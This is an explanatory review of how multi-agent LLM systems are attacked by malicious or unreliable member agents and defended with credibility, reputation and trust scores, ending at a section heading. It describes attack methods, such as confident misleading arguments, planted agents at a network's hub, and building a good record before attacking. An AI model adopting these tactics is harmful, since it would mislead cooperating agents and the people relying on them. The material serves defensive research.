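# Reputation and credit scores against malicious or unreliable agents in multi-agent LLM systems, compared with checks on reasoning

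## How groups of language-model agents work and how a bad member misleads them

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of large language models that work on one task and read each other's output. Each member, called an agent, receives messages and produces messages or actions. Developers build these groups to write software, solve mathematics problems or translate text, and hope the members will catch one another's mistakes. But one member can also persuade the others to accept an error. The members may also come from different developers, so nobody vouches for all of them.

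Defences against a bad member fall into two broad types. The first scores each agent on its behaviour in earlier tasks and gives low scorers less influence. The second checks whether the reasoning in a message is sound, regardless of which agent sent it.

### Five agents and a square root

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) gives an example of a discussion going wrong. Five agents receive the question "What is the square root of 42.25?" Four correctly answer 6.5, and the fifth answers 6. A majority vote at this point would return 6.5.

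In multi-agent debate, each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, a rule combines the final answers. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version with three agents and five rounds, in which every agent finishes a round before any starts the next. Suppose that in a group of five, four agents have the correct answer and the fifth argues with complete confidence for a wrong one, 6, giving a few lines of plausible working. It needs to persuade only two of the other four for 6 to win the vote three to two.

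The rule that turns separate answers into one is the aggregation. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = \Phi(m_T^{(1)}, \dots, m_T^{(N)}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the group's answer, $m_T^{(i)}$ is the message of agent $i$ in the last round $T$, and $\Phi$ is whatever function the designer chose. It may be a majority vote, or a judge (a further model that reads the final messages and decides). It may also be a weighted vote, which gives agent $i$ a weight $w_i$ and returns the answer with the largest total:

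$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i = y].$$

Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s final answer, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is $y$ and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, this is an ordinary majority vote.

Reputation scores are often used to set these weights, but the square-root example shows a limit of this approach. Setting the fifth agent's weight to zero after the debate leaves the vote tied two to two, because the agents it persuaded still count in full. To recover the answer 6.5, a defence would have to act earlier, by keeping the fifth agent's messages from the others or by exposing the false step in them.

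How far a bad message travels depends on the communication topology, meaning which agents receive messages from which others. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists complete networks, chains, rings, trees and stars as the usual shapes. In a complete network every agent is linked to every other, so five agents share ten two-way links. In a chain each agent passes its work to the next and the last one answers, so the fifth agent may see only a wrong 6 from the fourth. In a star all messages pass through a hub, so a bad member can do the most damage there.

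Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, by 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. However, they tested only two systems of each kind, and these differed in much besides their structure, so the ranking is fairly weak evidence about the effect of structure itself.

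### Malicious and unreliable agents

The fifth agent could have answered 6 because it was unreliable or because it was malicious. An unreliable agent is often wrong but isn't trying to do harm. A malicious agent tries to make the group fail, because someone built it or instructed it to do so, or compromised it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They take the word "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where it describes components that may behave arbitrarily, and use it for both faulty and adversarial agents. Faulty agents follow the protocol but make mistakes, while adversarial agents disregard it and may even send different messages to different neighbours. The other members cannot tell which sort of agent they are dealing with, because either could give the same wrong answer of 6.

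An unreliable agent still calls for a different response from a malicious one, because it can improve by listening to others. Lee and colleagues placed two weak models and one adversarial one among seven agents working on hard problems from the MATH dataset. Under a protocol in which each agent discards the neighbours' answers it rates lowest, the weak models' accuracy rose by between 4 and 13 percentage points, depending on the topology. Cutting off an unreliable agent would lose both this improvement and the agent's correct answers. Reducing its weight suits it better, since its past errors also predict its future ones fairly well, at least on similar questions.

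Little of this applies to a malicious agent. Better arguments from its peers will not change its aim, it can save its errors for the questions where they do the most damage, and it can behave well for as long as a good record is useful. Isolating it, by blocking its messages to some or all of the other agents, therefore makes more sense than reducing the weight of its vote. But a defence usually has only wrong answers as evidence, so one that isolates agents quickly will sometimes isolate an agent that is weak rather than malicious.

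### How much damage one member does

The broadest measurements come from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*. They began with five honest models, all copies of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training in different domains, and added one malicious model. They made the malicious model in four ways:

- prompting, with instructions to be deceitful and to answer wrongly from time to time;
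- activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and so pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction;
- supervised fine-tuning on wrong, misleading or unsafe answers;
- reinforcement learning with the reward turned upside down, so that worse answers earned more.

They tested eight methods of collaboration. Two were routers, which pick one model to answer each question. Two had the models exchange text, in one case through debate. Another two combined the models' scores for the next word, and the last two merged the models' parameters into a single model. The ten datasets covered safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following.

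One malicious model lowered performance by an average of 7.12% in reasoning and 7.94% in safety. Routing lost 13.8% on average, and in the worst settings the two routers lost 21.72% and 34.99%. Debate lost at most 4.79%. This is probably because a router that picks the malicious model gives it the whole question and no other model can object, while in a debate five other models also give answers.

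The mild result for debate deserves some suspicion, however. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, debate scored 65.3% with honest members only and 72.6% after the model with the inverted reward joined. Tested alone, that model scored 34.8%, slightly above the unmodified Qwen model's 33.1%. Its training had badly damaged its truthfulness and its handling of unsafe requests but not its arithmetic, so it was a poor test of sabotage on this dataset. The steered model, tested alone, solved no GSM8K problems and almost none on most of the other datasets, and peers may find output that bad easy to ignore. Yang, Ding and colleagues built none of the four specifically to persuade.

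They also tried to repair the damage in the routing and text-exchange systems, using the two most harmful kinds of malicious model and five of the datasets. An outside supervisor, either a judge or a reward model (a model trained to score answers), graded each member's first output, and the system disabled the lowest scorers before the collaboration began. This restored performance to 96.8% of its original level on average. Methods without a supervisor, such as letting the members vote out suspects, did about 4.5% worse, and the average across all methods was 95.31%. Safety was the hardest to restore. On CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline, recovery averaged 89.2% and fell to about 75% in the worst case.

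A debater whose only aim is to persuade does more harm. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found in *When collaboration fails* that one agent making coherent, confident and misleading arguments could lower a group's accuracy by 10–40% and raise agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or writing simple defences into the prompt did not reliably help. Generating several candidate responses and keeping the best, or retrieving documents to support a claim, could strengthen the attack. People normally use both techniques to improve answers, but here they made flawed arguments look more credible, even when the retrieved material was poor.

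Nilayam and colleagues tracked how honest agents change their answers during such a debate. The adversary was given a plausible wrong answer to each problem and told to commit to it, justify it briefly and skip any checking. The honest agents were copies of Llama-3.1-70B working on hard mathematics problems. With three copies in the group, the honest agents finished at 42% accuracy. When a different, honest model replaced one copy, they finished at 71%. When that model was adversarial instead, they finished at 22%.

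So an outside member is worth a good deal if it is honest, and a designer may not know whether it is. Nilayam and colleagues give a formula for the gamble. If an honest newcomer brings a gain $b$ and an adversarial one a loss $p$, admitting a newcomer pays on average as long as the probability that it is adversarial stays below

$$q^* = \frac{b}{b+p}.$$

They measure gain and loss by the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer, which gives $b$ = 53.9 points and $p$ = 0.9. These values put $q^*$ at about 98%, which would mean admitting nearly anyone. That estimate is too high, because 89% of changes in the all-Llama group already ended in a wrong answer, leaving an adversary almost no room to raise the share. With final accuracy in the same formula, the gain is 29 points, the loss is 20, and $q^*$ drops to about 59%.

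Stronger models seem to be less affected by a bad member. Nilayam and colleagues also ran trios of GPT-4.1 with one member made adversarial. On questions that every honest agent initially answered correctly, at least one honest agent ended up wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% without an adversary. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that on GSM8K, groups of seven kept their consensus in most topologies with up to six malicious members, whereas the classical limit of fewer than one third would allow only two. This result is hard to interpret, because a simple vote count cannot return the right answer if six of seven members hold to the same wrong one. The malicious members must have changed their answers or disagreed among themselves, or the aggregation must have given them less weight.

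There is also evidence that recent models rarely change their answers during debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, argue over 50 opinion questions in friendly, neutral and hostile tones. Members kept their initial option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no correct answer, and no member was malicious, so the result may not carry over to mathematics. If it does, agents would be hard to mislead by argument but also hard to correct. In the Llama experiment, the honest newcomer helped because the others revised their answers. Qian also cites several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat repeated independent answers from the same model, and in the square-root example a vote without any discussion would have been right.

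### What each family of defence reads

The two families of defence use different evidence. A record-based defence sets an agent's influence by a reputation, credit or credibility score based on the agent's conduct over many tasks. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' scheme, every agent starts with the same credibility score and the system updates the scores after each question, so an agent that keeps steering the group to answers like 6 gradually loses influence.

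A logic-based defence checks whether the steps in the current message follow and whether its claims have support. *PeerGuard* (2025) describes one for backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger in the input makes a compromised agent give the attacker's answer. Each agent assesses whether a peer's reasoning agrees with its final answer and whether that answer seems right. For the square root, a content check could be as simple as multiplying 6 by 6. Such a check needs no history, so it can work on the first question, but the checker must be competent enough to follow the argument. Using an existing score doesn't require that competence, though building the score requires some way to establish who was right on earlier questions.

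"Logic-based" is a descriptive label with no fixed usage in the literature. Yang, Xu and colleagues have no logic-based class. They sort defences by what each defence controls, and they group schemes that update trust from an agent's past interactions with schemes that update it from signals in its messages. The term "credit" can also mislead, since Feng and Pan's "credit-based" detector is a trained model that scores the text of a response in its context.

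Both families make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of honest agents, messages or tasks that a defence flags as malicious. The false negative rate is the share of malicious agents or messages that it misses. Both rates depend on what is counted. For example, suppose four honest agents and one malicious agent each send one message on each of 100 questions. The defence flags 20 messages from one weak but honest agent, each on a different question, and then isolates that agent. Its false positive rate is 5% by message, 20% by task and 25% by agent. If it also flags 60 of the malicious agent's 100 messages, its false negative rate is 40% by message and 0% by agent.

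## Weighting each agent's vote by its past answers

A designer who combines agents from several developers usually can't inspect their weights or internal activations, because the developers don't share them. An agent can also write convincing reasoning for a wrong answer. But the designer can still weight each agent's vote by its past answers, which only requires recording those answers and finding out later, for some questions, which were right.

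The score also doesn't have to distinguish weak agents from malicious ones, since the vote improves when either kind loses influence. Ebrahimi and colleagues' scheme works with open and closed models, needs no training, and doesn't require removing any agents. They also designed it to work when attackers are the majority. With equal weights, three attackers that agree on a wrong answer will always outvote two honest agents, but they lose if the honest agents have earned enough extra weight.

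### Reputation before language models

Scores for strangers on the internet are more than twenty years old. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, simply count. If a participant has received an amount $r$ of positive feedback and $s$ of negative feedback, its expected score is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a participant with seven good ratings and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. The added constants stop a single early rating from pushing the score to 0 or 1. Jøsang and Ismail also offer a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old feedback slightly each time new feedback arrives, so that a participant can't rely on good ratings from long ago. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to reports that AI agents file, except that newcomers start at 2/3.

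Counting works only if the ratings are honest. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina described in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), weights each rating by the reputation of whoever gave it. Each peer in a file-sharing network rates the others by its good downloads minus its bad ones. The algorithm sets negative totals to zero and scales each peer's ratings to sum to 1, which gives $c_{ji}$, the rating of peer $i$ by peer $j$. It then repeats

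$$t_i \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_j c_{ji}\,t_j + a\,p_i$$

until the trust values $t_i$ settle. The constant $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is above zero only for a few peers that the designers trust from the start. In simulations this cut the number of bad downloads even when 70% of the peers formed a malicious group. The pre-trusted peers are essential, because otherwise attackers could raise one another's trust by rating one another highly.

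Kamvar and colleagues also give perhaps the best argument for judging the sender rather than the item. A malicious peer can produce almost unlimited bad files, so catching them one at a time never ends, while identifying the peer deals with all of them. The same is true of an agent that can write a new misleading argument for every question. But the argument for judging the sender assumes that the agent keeps its identity. Jøsang and Ismail note that a participant can erase its record by changing its name.

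*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) was built to rate individual players in online games from team results. It gives each player an estimated skill $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, and adjusts the estimates most when a result is surprising. The displayed rating is $\mu - 3\sigma$, so a newcomer with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 25/3$ starts at zero and rises only as evidence accumulates.

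This method can distinguish individual players because they keep changing teams. If the same five always played together, each result would raise or lower all five ratings, without showing which players deserved the change. Debating agents often form a fixed group. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MiniRep*, the visible outcome of a debate is the combined answer, and nobody directly observes what each agent contributed to it.

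### From the group's answer to a score for each agent

One could avoid this problem by marking each agent's final answer separately. However, the attacker in the square-root example could then argue for 6 until two others believed it, switch to 6.5 at the end, and collect a good mark. Ebrahimi and colleagues did see adversarial agents move to the right answer late in a discussion, either to hide their role or because the honest agents had persuaded them. They therefore grade the group's answer and divide the credit or blame according to influence. One round goes as follows:

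1. Every agent's credibility score starts at 0.5 by default.
2. The agents answer, exchange messages and revise. The system combines their final answers, giving more weight to agents with higher scores.
3. An outside judge grades the combined answer with a reward $r_t$ between −1 (bad) and 1 (good).
4. Each agent receives a contribution score $c_t$, its share of responsibility for the combined answer. The shares sum to 1.
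5. The system updates each agent's credibility score:

$$\mathrm{CrS}_t = \mathrm{CrS}_{t-1}\,(1 + \eta\, c_t\, r_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how fast scores change. An agent's contribution determines how far its score moves, and the reward determines the direction. An agent that persuades all the others to accept a wrong answer has a high contribution and so loses the most, while an agent that influenced no one keeps its score.

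Ebrahimi and colleagues use two methods to combine the agents' answers by credibility. One turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the vectors, weighted by credibility, and returns the answer closest to that average. The other gives the answers and credibility scores to a coordinator, another language model, which writes the final answer. The coordinator can handle essays and code as well as numbers, but no formula guarantees that it will follow the scores.

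The contribution can also come from two places. If the agents don't communicate and the combination follows a formula, Ebrahimi and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time. Each arrival changes the reward that the team would receive, and an agent's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders of arrival:

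$$c_i = \sum_{S \subseteq O \setminus \{o_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\Big[R(S \cup \{o_i\}) - R(S)\Big].$$

Here $O$ is the set of all $N$ answers, $o_i$ is agent $i$'s answer, $S$ is a possible set of earlier arrivals, and $R(S)$ is the reward for the combined answer of that set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before agent $i$.

Suppose three agents decide by majority vote, with A and B giving the right answer, 6.5, and C answering 6. The team's reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a tie or an empty team. If the agents join in the order A, C, B, then A raises the reward from 0 to 1, C lowers it to 0 by creating a tie, and B raises it back to 1. Each agent's credit is the average change it makes to the reward over all six orders, which is 5/6 each for A and B and −2/3 for C. These credits sum to 1, the reward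 of the full team.

When the full team is wrong, the Shapley values sum to −1, so they must be divided by the reward to sum to 1, as the scheme requires. The paper doesn't mention this division, but without it the update would multiply an attacker's negative value by a negative reward and raise the attacker's credibility.

The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because its formula requires the reward for every possible subset of the team, which means 32 subsets for five agents and more than a million for twenty. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Debate requires even more computation because removing one agent changes what the others write, so each subset would need its own debate.

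Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use the judge to score agents in groups that communicate. The judge reads the message log, the individual answers and the final answer, then gives each agent a score between 0 and 1. The agents never see these scores, which makes the scores harder to manipulate. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that scores built this way develop much like those built from Shapley values. However, their evidence is a comparison of curves from different communication structures.

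### Three attackers against two honest agents

Suppose that two honest agents always answer correctly, three attackers always agree on the same wrong answer, and everyone starts at 0.5. The attackers hold a total weight of 1.5 and the honest agents 1.0, so the group is wrong and the reward is −1. Suppose also that the judge correctly puts all the blame on the attackers, with $\eta c = 0.1$ for each attacker and 0 for each honest agent. Every wrong round then multiplies each attacker's score by 0.9. The attackers' total falls from 1.5 to 1.35, 1.215, 1.094 and finally

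$$1.5 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.984.$$

After the group answers four questions wrong, the honest agents' votes outweigh the attackers' votes, and the group answers the fifth question correctly. Nobody has to remove an attacker or know in advance which agents are honest.

Four rounds is optimistic. The contributions sum to 1, so the three attackers can average at most a third each, and $\eta c = 0.1$ therefore requires $\eta$ to be at least 0.3. Ebrahimi and colleagues used $\eta = 0.1$. At that rate, each wrong round takes only a thirtieth off an attacker's score, and the honest agents need twelve wrong rounds to get ahead. The judge must also be able to tell the agents apart. If it divided the blame equally among all five, every score would shrink by the same factor and the attackers would stay in control indefinitely. A larger $\eta$ would speed up the recovery but also make each of the judge's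 mistakes more damaging.

The scores in the example also exceed their upper limit. Once the group starts answering correctly, the two honest agents share the credit, so with $\eta = 0.3$ their scores grow by 15% a round. After five correct rounds each score is about 1.006. Ebrahimi and colleagues define credibility as a number between 0 and 1 but describe no step that caps or rescales it. This doesn't affect a weighted vote, which depends only on the ratios between the scores. However, a coordinator that receives the scores as plain numbers might respond differently to a score of 1.3 on a scale that is supposed to end at 1.

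The two rounds printed in detail suggest that the program used a somewhat different rule from the printed formula. In one round the reward was −1, and an agent with a contribution of 0.20 kept its score of 0.5139, although the formula would have lowered it to 0.5036. Another agent, with a contribution of zero, rose from 0.4841 to 0.4940, although the formula would not have changed its score. All ten changes in the two rounds fit the formula, up to small rounding differences, if one first subtracts the average share of 1/5 from each contribution.

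Under that rule the agents' scores can't all inflate together. This reduces the problem with the upper limit, turning the twelve rounds into thirteen, but doesn't remove it. As a side effect, an honest agent loses credibility when it contributes less than average to a correct answer.

### Results with small models

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five agents, two honest and three instructed to introduce subtle mistakes. All five ran on the same small model, either Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) or Qwen2.5 (7 billion). GPT-4o mini was the judge, and for the mathematics problems it had a reference solution to compare with.

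The agents answered questions from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, and open-ended research questions. A separate test covered code. In one arrangement, the system drew six links between agents at random for each question. In the other, the agents formed a chain with the most credible first. The table gives accuracy with credibility scores in per cent and, in brackets, the gain in percentage points over the same coordinator without the scores.

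| Model and arrangement | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random links | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 52.0 (+51) |
| Llama, chain | 43.0 (+20) | 44.0 (+16) | 32.0 (+15) | 84.0 (+20) |
| Mistral, random links | 12.0 (+6) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86.0 (+14) |
| Mistral, chain | 13.0 (+11) | 32.0 (+6) | 8.0 (+6) | 77.0 (−7) |
| Qwen, random links | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (none given) | 59.0 (+17) |
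| Qwen, chain | 60.0 (+10) | 52.0 (+10) | 59.8 (+9) | 90.0 (+5) |

Scoring helped in 22 of the 24 cases, which is a good result for teams with a malicious majority. The size of the gains is less certain. The largest was 51 points, for Llama on research questions, where the coordinator without scores was right 1% of the time. The same kind of coordinator reached 64% in the chain, so something other than the lack of scores probably went wrong. The published accuracy curves cover only 100 questions each, so a gain of six points could easily be chance. Scores also can't supply an ability that the agents lack. With random links, scoring raised Mistral's accuracy on MATH only from 6% to 11.5%.

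When the agents didn't communicate, the gains were much smaller. With Llama agents and the Shapley value, credibility weights added 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU. Accuracy on GSM8K was 57.6%, higher than in either arrangement where the Llama agents communicated. The method of combining answers also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of communication, but the result fits the pattern that discussion gives attackers more opportunity to do damage.

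The main test compared credibility scoring with majority voting, with picking the answer most similar to all the others, and with having a single honest agent answer after the discussion. On MMLU, credibility scoring came first with all three models and majority voting came second. On GSM8K, majority voting came first and credibility scoring second, even though three of the five agents were attackers. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the contribution scores. They say the judge more often misreads who influenced whom in a long calculation, and its errors can give an attacker a higher weight than an honest agent.

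Another, simpler reason may be that the attackers didn't coordinate. Three agents that each invent a mistake in a word problem will often reach three different numbers, so two matching correct answers are enough to win. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, and if three attackers each chose one at random, at least two would match 78% of the time. A majority of attackers is therefore a much weaker threat when they don't agree on an answer, but the worked example above assumed that they do.

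Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested teams of five on MMLU with one to four attackers. Accuracy with scores stayed within about two points of 31%, while the other methods never passed 24%. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so even teams with only one attacker did little better than guessing. Their accuracy therefore had little room to fall as attackers were added, though the paper presents this stability as a strength.

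In a separate test with one honest agent and four attackers in a chain, scoring again beat the alternatives. But only the scored team's chain was ordered by credibility, so part of the advantage may come from the order of the agents.

The gap between the methods widened as the number of communication links grew. The other methods lost accuracy sharply, while credibility scoring stayed about 10 points ahead of them. Its accuracy levelled off at six links and fell beyond seven. Longer discussions also produce longer logs, which the system has to compress before the judge can read them, and compression may remove the exchange in which an attacker persuaded another agent.

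The clearest failure was on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. On 50 of them, a single Llama agent solved 32% before discussion and 16% afterwards. The coordinator with credibility scores solved 16% when the agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random. GPT-4o mini, the judge, often marked broken code as correct, and a judge too weak for the task can make the credibility scores useless.

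These tests all use attackers that follow one instruction throughout. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers became easier to influence after several rounds and that real adversaries may be more sophisticated. For instance, an attacker that behaves well until its score is high would start its attack with more weight than it had as a newcomer.

Zhang and colleagues ran the three older systems on language-model agents, as baselines for their own system. Three of the ten agents were malicious, and the agents did not discuss their answers. The tasks were in mathematics, programming and recognising emotions in text. Feedback came from estimates of answer quality, made without access to the correct answers. They compared seven baselines, including majority voting, on four measures.

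Without an attack, majority voting was the best baseline on three of the four datasets, reaching 59.25% on MATH. Across 112 attack conditions per dataset, a reputation system had the highest average score on all four. Beta reputation led on three, with 54.37% on MATH, and EigenTrust led on programming with 77.92%. TrueSkill never led. Even a simple count of past successes therefore seems to help when some agents are malicious, but to do slightly worse than an equal vote when none are.

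### Agents that rate one another

Credibility scoring depends on an outside judge. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, have the agents rate one another instead. In each round an agent proposes a solution and the others grade it. No agent may grade its own work. The system then averages the grades that agent $i$ received, giving more weight to raters with a better reputation:

$$w_i = \sum_j w_{j,i}\,\varphi_j, \qquad \varphi_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

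Here $w_{j,i}$ is agent $j$'s grade for agent $i$, and $r_j$ is agent $j$'s reputation, which starts at 0.5. If the average reaches a threshold set for the task, the agent's reputation rises:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \alpha\, w_i\,(1 - r_i).$$

With grades scaled from 0 to 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, an average grade of 0.85 raises a reputation of 0.5 to about 0.54. The factor $1 - r_i$ makes each gain smaller as the reputation approaches 1, so the reputation never exceeds 1. If the average grade is below the threshold, the reputation falls by $\beta w_i r_i$, with $\beta$ also 0.1. Under this formula, worse work leads to a smaller drop. An average grade of 0.5 lowers a reputation of 0.5 to 0.475, while a grade of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.495. Lou and colleagues write that worse work leads to a larger drop, which would be true if the factor were $1 - w_i$ instead of $w_i$.

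DRF then uses reputation to choose which agents work on the next task. This keeps excluded agents from persuading others in the discussion, which weighted voting alone doesn't prevent. The selection rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For each agent, the rule adds up its reputation, a term for what it charges, and a bonus that is larger the less often it has been chosen. The bonus gives newcomers and agents with an unlucky start another chance. Lou and colleagues want cheap agents, but the printed rule adds the cost where one would expect it to be subtracted.

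The DRF experiments used groups of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-R1, with prompts that set each agent's ability to low, medium or high. Across 30 programming tasks, the reputations of high-ability agents rose, those of low-ability agents fell, and those of medium-ability agents fluctuated. On HumanEval, with three agents chosen for each task, DRF solved 84.3%, 86.5% and 92.9% of the problems as the group grew. DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also rate one another, solved 80.2%, 83.1% and 88.3%. On logic puzzles, with five agents chosen, DRF led DyLAN by between 1.5 and 4.3 points. DRF also had lower average costs, but these were based on random numbers assigned to the agents.

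These experiments are better evidence about unreliable agents than about malicious ones. Lou and colleagues treat a malicious agent as equivalent to a low-ability one, which is prompted to give simple and mostly incorrect answers. The grading prompt instructs every agent to be a strict evaluator and includes no ability level. The bad agents therefore did poor work but apparently graded their peers honestly, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

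Dishonest grades would be a serious problem, because the reputations that weight the grades come from the grades themselves. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a similar scheme for shared knowledge bases, acknowledges that its argument for why honest agents come out ahead is circular, because it assumes that they already hold most of the weight. DRF's weights also differ very little, since reputations lie between 0 and 1 and the most trusted rater counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted. Three attackers with a reputation of 0.3 would still slightly outweigh two honest agents with 0.7. EigenTrust avoids the circularity by using pre-trusted peers, and credibility scoring avoids it by using a judge outside the group. DRF has neither, so nothing in its design would let an honest minority recover from a majority of dishonest raters.

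## Lowering trust in an agent and cutting its links

Reweighting the final vote came too late in the square-root example, because the votes of the agents the attacker had persuaded still counted in full. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete takeover. Six copies of Gemini 3 Flash had to choose a software tool for sending a text message and checking an SMS account's balance. The five honest agents initially chose the right tool, SMS_v2. The attacker argued that this obvious name was a trap and that the real tool was called petFood.

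The agents formed a star with the attacker at its edge, so only the hub read the attacker's messages. The hub switched to petFood after one round, and the other four honest agents switched a round later. All six still agreed on petFood in round ten. Even if the attacker's vote had counted for zero, petFood would still have won by five votes to none.

Trust therefore has to take effect during the discussion, by changing how much each agent listens to each of the others. A defence can lower an agent's influence on its neighbours, cut its links to them, or replace it with another agent.

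### How one stubborn agent moves a group

Abedini and colleagues explain such takeovers with a model that the social scientists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. An agent's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. After each round, agent $i$'s new belief is a mixture of three things:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t).$$

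Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s belief before hearing from anyone else, $b_i(t)$ is its current belief, and the sum is the weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs. The stubbornness $\gamma_i$ sets how strongly the agent holds on to its original belief. The constant $\alpha_i$ sets how the agent divides the remaining weight between its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The weights $w_{ij}$ sum to 1 and are the shares of attention that agent $i$ gives to each neighbour.

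Suppose two honest agents are certain that the square root of 42.25 is 6.5, while an attacker insists on 6 and never changes its mind. Let $b$ be the probability that each honest agent gives to the wrong answer, which starts at 0. If the honest agents have $\gamma = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and each listens equally to the other two agents, then

$$b(t+1) = 0.5\,b(t) + 0.5\,\big[0.5\,b(t) + 0.5 \times 1\big] = 0.75\,b(t) + 0.25.$$

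The probability that the honest agents assign to the attacker's answer rises to 0.25, then 0.44, then 0.58, and reaches 0.94 after ten rounds. The honest agents are the majority and start out certain of their own answer, but the attacker never moves towards them, so every round brings them closer to its answer.

If each honest agent gives the attacker only a tenth of its attention, $b$ is 0.40 after ten rounds, so 6.5 is still ahead. But $b$ passes one half in round 14 and continues towards 1. Abedini and colleagues prove that in any connected group where the honest agents have no attachment to their original beliefs, a single agent that never changes its belief eventually converts all of them, even if they give it little attention. Lower trust then only delays the takeover, although this may be enough if the discussion is short.

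Lower trust does more when the honest agents are slightly stubborn. With $\gamma = 0.2$, $b$ settles at 0.5 under equal attention, but at about 0.17 when the honest agents give the attacker a tenth of their attention, and they then keep the right answer indefinitely.

The attacker's position also affects how far the wrong answer spreads. In a group of six with the same slightly stubborn agents and equal attention, the honest agents' belief in the wrong answer settles at 67% if the attacker is the hub of a star and at 29% in a complete network. If the attacker is at the edge of the star, it settles at 21% for the hub and 14% for the other honest agents. Using trust scores to divide attention differently doesn't help against a malicious hub, because the agents around it have no other neighbour to listen to.

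### How well the model fits real agents

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the much smaller Ministral-3-14B. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on commonsense and 100 on choosing a software tool, and reported their probabilities after each of ten rounds. The attacker received a random wrong answer to defend for each question.

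Attack success here means the share of honest agents that start with the right answer and end with a wrong one, on questions the group answers correctly without an attacker. It averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33% in a complete network and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star, which is the order the model predicts.

The equation also followed the reported beliefs closely. It explained 85% to 98% of their variation when fitted to all ten rounds, depending on the model and dataset. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to the first seven rounds and used it to predict the last three, it explained 77% to 97%. Ministral had the weakest fit on both tests.

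These figures probably overstate how naturally language models follow the equation, because the agents' prompts included traits inspired by it. For example, highly agreeable agents had to shift their belief by 70–80% when a peer offered any reasoning, while the least agreeable had to keep the same probabilities in most rounds. Agents that follow such instructions will behave much like an averaging formula. Beliefs also tend to settle within ten rounds, which makes the last three rounds easier to predict. The effect of the attacker's position is stronger evidence, since it was not in any prompt.

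According to the model, three changes could protect a group: adding honest agents, making them harder to persuade, and reducing their trust in the attacker. Adding agents generally helped in the experiments, but each extra agent costs money to run.

Making agents harder to persuade had mixed results. When the hub was malicious, changing the honest GPT-OSS-120B agents from highly to moderately agreeable cut attack success on the commonsense questions from 99% to 31%. In a complete network, the same change raised it from 5% to 13%, probably because an agreeable agent there hears four honest peers as well as the attacker, and they can persuade it to return to the right answer. Stubborn agents also find it harder to reach any agreement, and one that is honest but mistaken pulls the others towards its mistake. Abedini and colleagues therefore prefer to lower trust in particular agents.

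### Trust scores during the discussion

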